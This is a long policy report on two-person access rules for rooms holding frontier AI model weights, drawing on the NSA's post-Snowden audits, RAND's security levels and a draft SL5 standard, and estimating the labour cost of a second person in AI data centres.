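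The evidence for independent checks is mixed, since the 2026 trial found a benefit only for experienced nurses. The checks also take time that staff may not have. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, had no colleague free or believed the risk was low. Reminders, feedback and barcode audits improved compliance in some studies, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. An AI company that opens its racks only a few times a week could find the time more easily than a busy ward. Its staff would probably be even more likely to think the risk was low, because most would never see a theft.

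Staged violations give people something to find. A manager might ask a technician to put a dummy drive in a bag and see whether the partner reports it. In a surprise test at Minot two months before the flight, a two-person crew failed the same shelter procedure, but nobody made enough use of the result, and the sergeant on that crew was on the handling team in August. Tests also have to be frequent. After 2001, US regulators increased mock attacks on each nuclear power plant from about one every eight years to one every three, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Even one every three years is too seldom to keep a particular guard alert on a particular night.

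Even monthly tests give only a rough measure. Suppose a team catches all 12 staged thefts in a year. If its true detection rate were 78 percent, it would still have a

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05, or 1 in 20

chance of a perfect score. A company would need to pool results from many teams to know how well its rule was working, and staff would have to be unable to tell a test from a normal visit.

Short shifts plausibly help the second person stay alert. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as a session goes on, often within half an hour. Those experiments mostly involved one person at a display, so they do not show how long a technician can usefully watch a colleague. Splitting the watch on a four-hour repair between two people seems sensible, but the handover needs care because the new watcher has not seen what happened earlier.

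Recorded video helps only if somebody looks at it. Cameras at Minot photographed both pylons on their way to the aircraft, and the pictures clearly showed that one had no signs. Investigators used the pictures after the warheads had flown to Louisiana. Reviewing a random sample is more likely to reveal a bad habit than a single theft. If a reviewer watches one visit in ten, a thief who steals once has a 10 percent chance of appearing in the sample. A partner who looks at a phone on 20 visits has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once, and the company can correct the problem before a thief takes advantage of it.

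## What happened when the NSA adopted a two-person rule?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, announced a two-person rule in June 2013, the month Edward Snowden's leaks became public. Its experience is probably the closest precedent for an AI company, because it was trying to protect files that anyone with the right access could copy, stored on servers in many buildings. Government auditors later visited some of the server rooms to check how well the new controls were working.

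### What Snowden's access allowed

Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii as a contract system administrator. Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, told the House Intelligence Committee on 18 June that an administrator helps run a system or part of a network, including its auditing, according to the transcript in *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*. An administrator may therefore control some of the records that would reveal a theft.

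The Washington Times (2013) reported from the hearing that about 1,000 administrators had that level of access in certain parts of the network, and that most of them were contractors. Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair* reports that Snowden was also responsible for a site on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and that this role let him move files freely. Pentagon auditors later estimated that he stole about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Alexander said in an interview quoted by Rappler that there were no warning signs at the time.

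### Two measures with similar names

Alexander told the committee that the NSA was working on a two-person rule for administrators and on a way to block people from taking information out of its systems. He called this "work in progress" and gave no details.

Press accounts differed on what the rule covered. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* described a rule requiring two people of comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data. Sampson's *This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak* described a rule for copying data to portable devices. A news item that LinuxSecurity reposted said an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. In the same item, Alexander said the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix, so the rule would take time to spread.

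The NSA's program, Secure the Net, had 40 initiatives. One was two-person access to data centers and machine rooms, which hold the agency's servers and storage. Another was two-stage authentication, an extra check on system administrators before they could use their special access. The public version of the audit does not define the second stage, which may have been another credential from the same administrator rather than a check involving a second person.

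### What the auditors found

Congress asked for an audit of the program, which the Defense Department Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The government has since declassified the report with heavy redactions. From January to July 2016, the auditors examined 7 of the 40 initiatives, choosing ones they thought carried higher risks. They visited NSA Washington (the agency's headquarters), NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

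Several of the initiatives concerned "privileged" users, such as administrators, whose accounts can do more than an ordinary user's. Another concerned data transfer agents, the people allowed to move data on removable media such as USB drives.

| Initiative | When the NSA reported it complete | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Count the system administrators | August 2013 | Effective |
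| Create a new model for system administration | December 2014 | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Still under way | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Still under way | Partly implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | March 2014 | Not effective |
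| Monitor privileged users with software | Not given | Not effective |

The auditors checked two-person access by reading each site's procedures, reviewing logs, interviewing the managers of the rooms and trying to get into server racks. They found that staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry, but that controls inside the rooms were weaker. The NSA had no guidance on managing keys, and the auditors saw unlocked racks and other unsecured equipment at NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and the North Carolina laboratory. They also judged that the agency did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment in the rooms.

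Even when two people have to enter together, open racks let a technician working on one server reach all the others. The missing guidance on keys also matters, because a locked rack gives little protection if nobody knows who has the key.

The North Carolina laboratory was the only one of the four sites that the NSA did not control, because the agency was a tenant there. But the auditors also found unlocked racks in Texas and Utah, so renting space can't fully explain why racks were left unlocked.

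The redactions hide how many racks were open, what the servers held and most of the details of how two-person access worked. The public therefore can't tell from the audit how often anyone was alone in a machine room. The auditors also chose the four sites by judgment, not at random, so finding open racks at three of them does not mean that three-quarters of all NSA sites had them.

The NSA had also not extended two-stage authentication to all high-risk users, and officials had no formal process for deciding which administrators in one group to include first.

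### How an initiative came to be complete

In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 initiatives. Two-person access was still under way a year later, so the agency may not have counted it among the 34. The initiatives to reduce the number of people with special access are a better example of how an initiative could be complete only on paper.

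According to the Defense Department Inspector General, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had before the leaks. Officials said they had relied on a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, they took privileged access away from some users and made them apply by email to get it back. The agency then reported that it had reduced the number of privileged users. Auditors repeatedly asked for the number before and after the change, or the number of people removed, but officials could not document any of these figures.

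The purge did give the NSA a list of people who had privileged access. The auditors thought the agency should have used that list as the starting point for reducing their number. Instead, the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began enrolling under the new system.

Much the same happened with data transfer agents. The old list had become corrupted in the months before the leaks, so officials estimated how many agents there had been. In January 2014 they required all agents to reapply. Fewer applied than officials had estimated, and officials declared the initiative complete, though they admitted the estimate was unsubstantiated. The number of approved agents grew for the next 12 months.

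In some cases, officials reported an initiative as complete before they had written the internal report on it. The agency had also never set out how it would measure completion.

### The agency's reply

The NSA accepted all the recommendations, although the auditors thought some of its answers were incomplete. Its chief information officer objected to parts of the criticism, arguing that the agency had acted quickly after the leaks because it urgently needed to limit the danger from insiders, and that it had not been feasible to finish every initiative by the director's June 2015 deadline. Federal Times' *Secure the Net initiative found to be an overall failure for NSA* identifies the official as Gregory Smithberger, who called the progress a "good news" story.

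The agency also wrote that there were "no silver bullets" in security and that it relied on several layers of defense. In a later statement to FCW's *Watchdog*, it said that it ran one of the most complicated computing environments in the world.

The auditors agreed that the NSA had been working in a fluid situation and that nobody could eliminate every insider risk, but they still thought it should have had a plan. Urgency is a good explanation for decisions made in the summer of 2013, but a weaker one for racks that were open in 2016. The agency did not finish assessing the risks to its systems until April of that year, when many of the initiatives were supposedly complete. Layered security is sound in principle, but each layer has to work, and the auditors found faults in five of the seven they examined.

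### Later audits

The NSA's inspector general began publishing unclassified versions of the office's twice-yearly reports in 2018. The first described "many instances of non-compliance" with rules for protecting networks and data, according to The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling*.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2020) lists, among significant outstanding inspection findings, that two-person access controls "are not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms". The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), which runs to the end of September 2021, repeats the sentence, so the matter was still open, though inspectors may not have found new violations in between. Neither report gives the number of sites or explains what was wrong with the controls.

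The 2021 report also covers an audit of the NSA's work against insider threats. The auditors found increased risks in several areas, including the removal of classified material, but could not give details publicly. Security staff could not account for 46 percent of the paper forms used when they confiscated items from visitors and others at NSA sites. The forms passed through several offices.

Elsewhere in the NSA, two people were supposed to validate the automated rules that chose collection sites for surveillance targets. The inspector general found that there were too few staff to do this consistently. Although this procedure checked data rather than physical access, a server room that needs two people at three in the morning could easily have the same problem.

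Other Defense Department sites also left server racks unsecured. The Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System Technical* (2018) reports on visits to 5 of the 104 Defense Department locations that managed technical information about missile defenses. Auditors found weaknesses at all five and unsecured server racks at two. These findings concern locks and keys rather than two-person access, but the report includes the reasons for them, while those in the NSA audit are mostly redacted.

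At one location, the data center's manager did not know that racks and their keys had to be secured, and thought it was enough to limit who could enter the room. At the other, the auditors found an unlocked rack with a sign saying that the door must stay locked at all times. Network staff had fixed a server problem and had not told the assistant security manager when they finished, so nobody came to lock the rack.

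Neither explanation involves bad intent. The first manager trusted the outer door, and the network staff forgot a phone call. An AI company could prevent the second lapse by refusing to close a repair ticket until the rack's sensor shows that the door is locked.

### Would the rule have stopped Snowden?

Two-person access to machine rooms would probably not have stopped Snowden. Public accounts describe him using his administrator's access to move files through the agency's systems, which a two-person rule at the server room door would not prevent. But the Defense Department Inspector General says only that he used "various techniques", so physical access to a server might have played a part.

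Requiring a second administrator to approve transfers would have come closer to what Snowden did. But moving files was part of the job, and an approver would have needed a way to tell an ordinary transfer from a theft. If Snowden copied the documents evenly over ten months, the rate would have been

1,500,000 ÷ 300 days = 5,000 documents a day.

An approver who spent ten seconds on each document would have needed almost 14 hours a day, so the second person would have had to judge each request as a whole by its size, destination and stated purpose. That could have worked if somebody had asked why one administrator needed so much material, but Snowden might also have obtained a broad approval early and kept using it.

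Some of the less conspicuous initiatives also fit the case better than a two-person rule for machine rooms. Limits on removable media make it harder to carry files away, and monitoring software might have detected the volume taken. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) concluded from Alexander's testimony that the cause was too many people having access. Reducing the number of administrators would have addressed that. Suppose again that one person in 1,000 would misuse their access. The chance of having at least one such person is 63 percent among 1,000 administrators and 39 percent among 500. Requiring two people to enter a machine room doesn't reduce the risk from anyone who can misuse their access from a desk.

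The physical rule could still be worth having, because once an agency makes it difficult to copy data over the network, a determined insider has more reason to go to the server racks.

### Trying the rack door

In both cases, an auditor found the problem by looking at the rack. The missile-defense manager did not know the rule, so would have had no reason to report a violation. Staff at the other site, if asked for evidence, might have sent a photograph of the sign.

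An inspection does not have to cover every rack, but a small sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose one rack in 20 at a large data center is unlocked. An inspector who tries 20 racks at random has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent

chance of finding at least one. Trying 60 raises the chance to about 95 percent, and would take perhaps half an hour. The inspector should choose the racks, because a site manager will naturally lead a visitor to the tidiest aisle, and should arrive unannounced, because locking a rack takes seconds.

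The test also needs a definition of success that the company wrote down beforehand. "Implement two-person access" is too vague. A better standard would be that every rack is locked unless a pair is working on it, that staff can produce every key on request, and that the door system's records show nobody alone in the room for longer than the grace period. An inspector can check the first two in person, but the third requires the records for the whole period since the last visit, because someone may have been alone in the room between visits.

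Inspections do not by themselves fix the problems they find. The NSA's director wanted the initiatives finished by June 2015, but more than six years later the agency's inspector general still listed two-person access as an unresolved problem. An AI company could decide in advance that a room that fails an inspection may not hold its most valuable weights until it passes another. Losing that use of the room would be expensive enough to get a manager's attention, but it would also give the manager a reason to hope that the inspector misses problems.

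## What do current proposals require for rooms that hold frontier weights?

The most detailed rules for rooms where AI companies keep frontier weights are still voluntary proposals, and several of them build on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report describes five security levels, from SL1, which would stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND intended the levels as a guide to which precautions would stop which attackers, not as a standard for companies to comply with.

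### RAND's security levels

Each level keeps the precautions of the levels below it. At SL2, a company needs a guarded data center that admits only authorized people and logs its visitors. An ordinary cloud provider's data center meets these requirements.

At SL3, anyone going from a public area to the servers must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Staff sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorized devices about once a month. An authorized person may still enter alone, and the rules that involve more than one person concern data and code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

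SL4 adds a requirement that guards and electronic systems ensure that "no single individual or pair of individuals" can reach the protected servers without further approval or validation. This is stricter than a two-person rule in one respect, because two dishonest employees working together can't get in on their own. But it doesn't require anyone to watch what people do once they are inside. SL4 also bans phones, laptops and USB sticks in or near the protected area, which removes the most convenient tools for copying and keeps a second person from being distracted by a phone.

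RAND forbids working alone only at SL5, where even authorized staff may not interact with the system unless other trusted and authorized people are present. Several armed guards protect the area, and inspectors check the equipment about once a week for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. Because SL5 includes the SL4 rule, a pair would need someone else's approval to enter and would then have to stay together.

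If a company keeps its weights on a completely isolated network, RAND would also require several people to approve any removal of information, whether on paper or on a drive, and would limit removals to 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months to remove. However, RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would settle for a copy compressed to four bits per parameter. A trillion-parameter model compressed this way would fill 500 gigabytes and take 10 months to remove.

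SL5 includes bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten. Threats remain a danger even under a two-person rule. The Northern Bank gang reached the bank's keyholders through their families, so the protection would have to extend to staff members' homes.

RAND (2026) has since extended the framework from weights to algorithmic insights. A colleague watching for storage drives does much less to protect insights, because an engineer can leave with an important idea in their head.

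### Two people in a Red Zone

Thiergart and colleagues, who lead the SL5 Task Force at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into specific controls. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the same institute, acknowledges that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5.

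The draft's rule for rooms applies to Red Zones, hardened areas where a company may store or process protected information. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Only people at SenL-5, the highest of five sensitivity levels, may enter unescorted. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and people at the second-highest level, and the company must log everything the escorted people do.

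An outside repair specialist is not an authorized person, so at least two SenL-5 holders would have to accompany the specialist, the same minimum as in the Air Force's rule for nuclear weapons.

Red Zones can include offices as well as server rooms. The draft puts the company's most sensitive research on an isolated network and requires all of that network's hardware and access points to be inside Red Zones. The network can extend to remote offices, for example in San Francisco. Read literally, the rule would require every researcher at a desk in such an office to have SenL-5 clearance or an escort all day. But the draft describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of the weights, so a company would have to clear far more people than that description suggests or keep most of its researchers off the network.

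"At all times" is also ambiguous. The likelier meaning is that nobody may be inside a Red Zone alone, since the draft explains the phrase as "two-person integrity" and calls for motion detectors inside the zone, which are most useful when nobody is there. The phrase could also mean that the zone may never be empty, which would require staff around the clock.

The draft does not require the second person to pass a technical test, so a company that checked only clearances could repeat the weakness of Microsoft's digital escorts, who often lacked the technical skill to judge the work they supervised.

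The draft requires a vestibule at every entrance and exit but sets no limit on how long the first person through can be alone inside, so each company would have to choose its own.

The draft adopts the US intelligence agencies' response times for intrusion alarms. Guards must arrive within five minutes if secrets are outside approved containers, and within 15 if they are locked inside. At one gigabyte per second, an intruder with access to readable weights could copy 300 gigabytes in five minutes, or 15 percent of a 2-terabyte model. Breaking into locked racks would take up some of that time.

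The draft also leaves open how to separate the Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems with direct access to the weights, from the rest of a Red Zone. The enclaves might have their own racks, rooms or building. If only a rack door separates them, any pair allowed into the Red Zone can stand next to the most valuable servers.

A web copy of the draft was still numbered 0.1 after an update on 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). The SL5 Task Force's updated *Security Architecture Overview* keeps both the SenL-5 requirement and two-person integrity for unescorted access. The team is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to *Guy*, a MATS profile of one of the draft's authors.

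### Two approvals for operations on weights

A separate control in the draft requires dual authorization for sensitive commands. Each company chooses which commands to cover, with emphasis on operations involving its most capable models or the keys that protect those models. At least one approver of any operation on weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company would enforce the rule by using software that waits for both approvals or by splitting a cryptographic key between the approvers.

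The approvers don't have to be in the room, so this control supplements the Red Zone rule but can't replace it. Loading a complete model onto a drive for transport would require both.

Neither control requires the approvers to be different people from the pair in the room. Two corrupt custodians could therefore approve an export and then carry it out. RAND's SL4 rule would close this gap if a company applied it alongside the draft, because it requires even a pair to get someone else's approval.

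### Five sensitivity levels

The draft assigns every job a sensitivity level based on its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Employees in jobs with higher levels have greater obligations.

| Level | What the employee accepts | In a Red Zone |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring | Escort required |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Escort required |
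| SenL-4 | Notice of travel and dual authorization | Escort required |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company | No escort, but two people present |

Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company checks it against sources a private employer may lawfully use. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and their references. It rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

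That is less frequent than RAND recommends. At SL3, two levels below the draft's target, RAND already calls for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights. At SL4, it adds a program comparable to the military's reliability program for nuclear duty, with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough to protect against the attackers they describe. A private employer can't search intelligence files, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The draft also does not settle how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

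It presents dual authorization partly as compensation for this weakness, and simple arithmetic gives some support. Suppose private checks miss two bad insiders in every 1,000 people, while government checks would miss one. With the correlation of 0.05 between partners used earlier, the chance that both members of a pair are corrupt is

0.002² + 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.998 ≈ 0.000104, or about 104 in a million.

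That is twice the figure for the better-vetted pair but far below the 2,000 in a million for one person working alone. The advantage shrinks if a foreign intelligence service can get two people through the same gap in the private checks.

The revised text of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers two ways to vet people. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and clears staff. The task force considers this the stronger option, but it may need new legal authority. The second is the system of sensitivity levels, which a company can run by itself. The revised text applies its vetting requirement to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, a much smaller group than everyone who works in a Red Zone. This might ease the problem of researchers in offices, but the overview still requires SenL-5 for the whole zone.

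Government help with personnel vetting has become more plausible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Companies may still be wary, because officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Officials dropped the idea from an executive order that month after the industry objected.

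Certification is another weak point, because under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. The NSA's record is a reason for doubt, since outside auditors found that initiatives the agency had reported as complete were ineffective.

### Keeping people out of the building

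The draft requires people to watch each other, but a company could also design a data center that needs very few people. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models. These sites strictly partition the system and connect its parts with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers check the most important components with mathematical proofs. RAND says companies could build such sites today with proven technology.

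The design restricts physical access, fixes the software in advance and limits outside connections. Fixed software would be difficult for a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks. RAND acknowledges that the constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* for a site that has to withstand a state attacker. Their slides compare the data center to a factory. They chose custom equipment with no networking, restricted what could physically enter, and minimized the number of people on site. They also accepted that the service would be intermittent and could tolerate delays.

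Tolerance for repair delays matters because hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If a site had one failure an hour and sent in a pair each time, staff would enter the server room 168 times a week. If the site could leave broken machines off until a weekly visit, staff would enter only once. Fewer visits give a corrupt pair fewer chances and make it easier to bring in an independent observer.

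RAND's 2024 report described a more radical version of the idea, a hardware security module large enough to run a model. The weights would exist in readable form only inside a tamperproof device that could answer requests and do limited further training but could not output the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other options but knew of no existing implementation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for a similar device, one machine with a minimal interface that would replace a large stack of hardware and software, but cautions that it would not be a complete solution.

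Such a device would make a technician alone in the server room much less dangerous. Someone would still have to load the weights into it, and two-person control would be most valuable during that step, which could resemble one of IANA's key ceremonies.

### What general standards cover

Several organizations have called for a security standard specific to AI data centers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes sites that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. The threats it lists include states and sophisticated insiders. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that NIST develop a standard with the Defense Department, the NSA's AI Security Center and industry.

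A NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for comment from July to September 2026, analyzes threats to the computing environment of an AI data center. They identify model theft as a major threat and mention that some high-security sites could limit how fast data leaves. But they leave the site perimeter, the building and the people who work there to a related initiative, so any NIST rule on who may be alone with the servers would probably come from that initiative.

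A company that wants a two-person rule now can take one from a general catalogue of security controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026) requires two authorized people with separate cards, keys or PINs to enter highly sensitive areas, such as a safe or a high-security cage. It covers only entry, so the company would need its own rule requiring the second person to stay. NIST uses "dual authorization" for a different control, the approval of commands.

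### What developers have said publicly

Developers' public statements are mostly about who must approve access. In 2023 Anthropic recommended "two-party control" for the systems that companies use to develop, train and run frontier models. No employee would have permanent access to the most important systems, and anyone who needed access would have to justify it and get a coworker to approve it for a limited time. In 2024 OpenAI described requiring several people to approve any access to stored research models. In both cases, the approver can be far from the servers.

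OpenAI also listed two-person rules that year among the physical security measures it expected AI data centers to need. This comes closer to requiring two people to be present in a room, but OpenAI was describing what the industry should build, not making a promise about its existing sites.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework used RAND's security levels as a reference and recommended different levels for different dangerous capabilities. A company that fully met SL3 would need several approvals to copy its weights but could still let a technician work alone in the server room, because RAND does not require a second person there until SL5.

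The draft SL5 standard acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer. It states that being listed does not imply endorsement, so these contributions do not commit either company to follow the two-person rule.

Some developers are working to reduce what staff can access. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, lists restricted operator access as one guarantee of a service that runs models on protected hardware. This restriction would limit administrators whether they act alone or in pairs, but it might not stop someone who physically attacks the chips.

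*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes a hypothetical AI lab. The lab requires more than one party for access to its most sensitive assets and limits how much data employees' devices can send out. Its security is meant to resist unsophisticated insiders and non-state attackers, and its threat model excludes sophisticated insiders and states. A real company with the same aims could reasonably decide that requiring two people in the server room is not worth the cost.

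Companies that have made no public commitment may still forbid people to work alone. RAND advises companies at SL4 to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive, and outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that follows this advice and keeps a strict rule private from one that has no rule.

### The proposals compared

| Source | Who | Where | Presence or approval | Enforcement | Status |
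|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Several people, including an executive | Each full copy of the weights | Approval | Restricted interfaces and monitoring | Benchmark, 2024 |
| RAND, SL4 | Someone other than the person or pair entering | Routes to the protected servers | Approval | Guards and electronic systems | Benchmark, 2024 |
| RAND, SL5 | At least two trusted people | Systems that hold weights | Presence | Armed guards and electronic systems | Benchmark, 2024 |
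| Thiergart and colleagues, room rule | Two authorized people; SenL-5 holders escort everyone else | Red Zones | Presence | Vestibules and activity logs | Draft 0.1, updated June 2026 |
| Thiergart and colleagues, command rule | Two people, at least one with SenL-5 | Operations on weights | Approval | Split keys or approval software | Draft 0.1, updated June 2026 |
| RAND, inference centers | Restricted access | Purpose-built sites | Limits presence | Design of the site | Proposed design, August 2026 |
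| Guo and Tomlinson | Staff are outside the scope | Computing environment only | Physical access is outside the scope | Left to a related initiative | Draft; comments closed September 2026 |
| Secure Controls Framework | Two authorized people | Highly sensitive areas | Both needed for entry | Separate cards, keys or PINs | Published; voluntary |
| Anthropic | An employee and a coworker | Systems for frontier models | Approval | Time-limited access | Recommendation, 2023 |
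| OpenAI | Several approvers | Stored research models | Approval | Access controls | Company statement, 2024 |

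## What does two-person access cost in a round-the-clock AI data center?

A two-person rule mainly adds labor costs, which depend on whether the second person is always on duty in the room or comes only when a technician has to enter.

### A second person on every shift

A post that someone fills at every hour of the year takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. After vacation, sick leave and training, a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so one post needs

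8,760 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 4.9 employees.

The closest official job category is probably computer network support specialist. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), these specialists earned an average of $39.36 an hour in May 2025. Wages were 68.5 percent of what private employers spent on full-time staff in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), and benefits such as paid leave were the rest. An hour of work therefore costs the employer about $39.36 ÷ 0.685 = $57.46, and a post costs

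$57.46 × 8,760 ≈ $503,000 a year.

A security guard at the average wage of $20.42 would cost about $261,000 but could seldom judge a repair. Both estimates are probably low because the wage survey leaves out overtime and extra pay for night shifts. Someone who understands the hardware and can pass deep vetting might cost twice the average.

A site with ten separate server rooms would need 49 extra employees to keep a second person in each room around the clock, at a total cost of about $5 million a year. If the draft SL5 standard means that a Red Zone may never be empty, each zone needs two people on duty at all times, which takes almost ten employees, even when nothing needs repair.

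### A second person for every repair

Pairing people only when someone has to enter is cheaper if the room is usually quiet. The cost then depends on how often hardware fails. Meta's report on training one of its language models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator. About 78 percent had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Using the exact cluster size of 16,384 and scaling in proportion, 100,000 GPUs would have

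419 ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 47 interruptions a day.

If each one needed an hour of physical work, the second person would spend about 17,300 hours a year in the room. That would take 9.6 employees and cost about $1 million a year.

Newer figures range from somewhat lower to much higher. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At eight GPUs per server, this comes to 29 a day for 100,000 GPUs. But they also estimate one failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day. The two figures could differ because larger jobs fail disproportionately often or because the servers hold fewer than eight GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs. That rate would mean 61 failures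 a day for 100,000 GPUs, although 17 failures are too few to extrapolate reliably to a cluster about 200 times larger.

The figure of 9.6 employees also assumes partners are never idle. With 47 one-hour visits a day, two partners are busy on average, but if faults occur at random, the site will need more than four at once about 5 percent of the time. Keeping four on duty around the clock would take 19 or 20 employees and cost about $2 million a year.

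### How many faults need a visit

Many interruptions end without anyone touching the hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites two very different results. At ByteDance, TikTok's owner, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training software could resolve 73 percent. The remaining failures needed a hardware reset, repair or replacement, and operators can often do a reset remotely. At the cluster Lablup studied, 10 of the 17 failures produced an error code, and for all 10 the chipmaker recommended restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

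Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during its 54 days. Technicians may have made more repairs than that, because software can move a job to a spare server and leave the broken one for later.

On the other hand, one fault may need several visits. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline, and the machine goes through many hours of tests. A diagnostic system then identifies the likely faulty part from more than 100 replaceable parts, and a technician carries out the prescribed repair. Often the technician only has to unplug a part and plug it back in. The machine goes through the tests again, and if it fails, the cycle repeats.

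Better diagnosis therefore means fewer visits. On one newly released type of GPU machine, Google's AI system diagnosed 72 percent of repair jobs correctly, compared with 60 percent for the hand-written rules it replaced. If every wrong diagnosis leads to another visit and the chance of a correct diagnosis stays the same each time, the average falls from 1.7 visits per repair to 1.4. In live use, the system cut average repair time by 18 percent on one GPU platform and 16 percent on Google's own chips.

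Counts of interruptions also leave out some work, such as maintaining the cooling system, laying new cables, upgrading equipment and replacing parts that failed without stopping a job. Network links are a large source of faults. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each link lasts five years on average. With one link per GPU, about 55 would fail every day. The interruption counts already include some of these link failures.

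The table shows how the cost of the second person varies for 100,000 GPUs. The fault rates and the highest and lowest shares of faults that need a visit come from the studies above, but the hours are assumptions.

| Estimate | Faults a day | Share needing a visit | Hours in the room per fault | Extra employees | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 27% | 1 | 1.6 | $0.2 million |
| Llama 3, scaled up | 47 | 100% | 1 | 9.6 | $1.0 million |
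| Middle | 61 | 50% | 2 | 12.4 | $1.3 million |
| High | 80 | 77% | 4 | 50 | $5.2 million |

### Waiting for a partner

When a technician has to wait for a colleague, expensive equipment sits idle for longer. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the Ohio data center of that name has a capital cost of $17.8 billion and the computing power of 536,000 H100s, a widely used GPU. Spread over five years, the capital cost is about $0.76 an hour per H100 equivalent. If a server with eight H100s waits an extra hour for a second technician, the idle time costs about $6. If a training job on 100,000 H100s waits that hour, it costs about $76,000.

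Operators therefore try not to make a whole job wait for a repair. Salpekar and colleagues describe keeping some GPUs on standby to replace failed ones, but restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs still takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44 percent of the time goes to useful training. Their new method raises that to 80 percent by letting most of the cluster keep working while the affected group recovers. No technician could reach a rack and finish a repair in those few minutes, so recovery depends on spares, and a two-person rule would not slow it as long as the site has some left.

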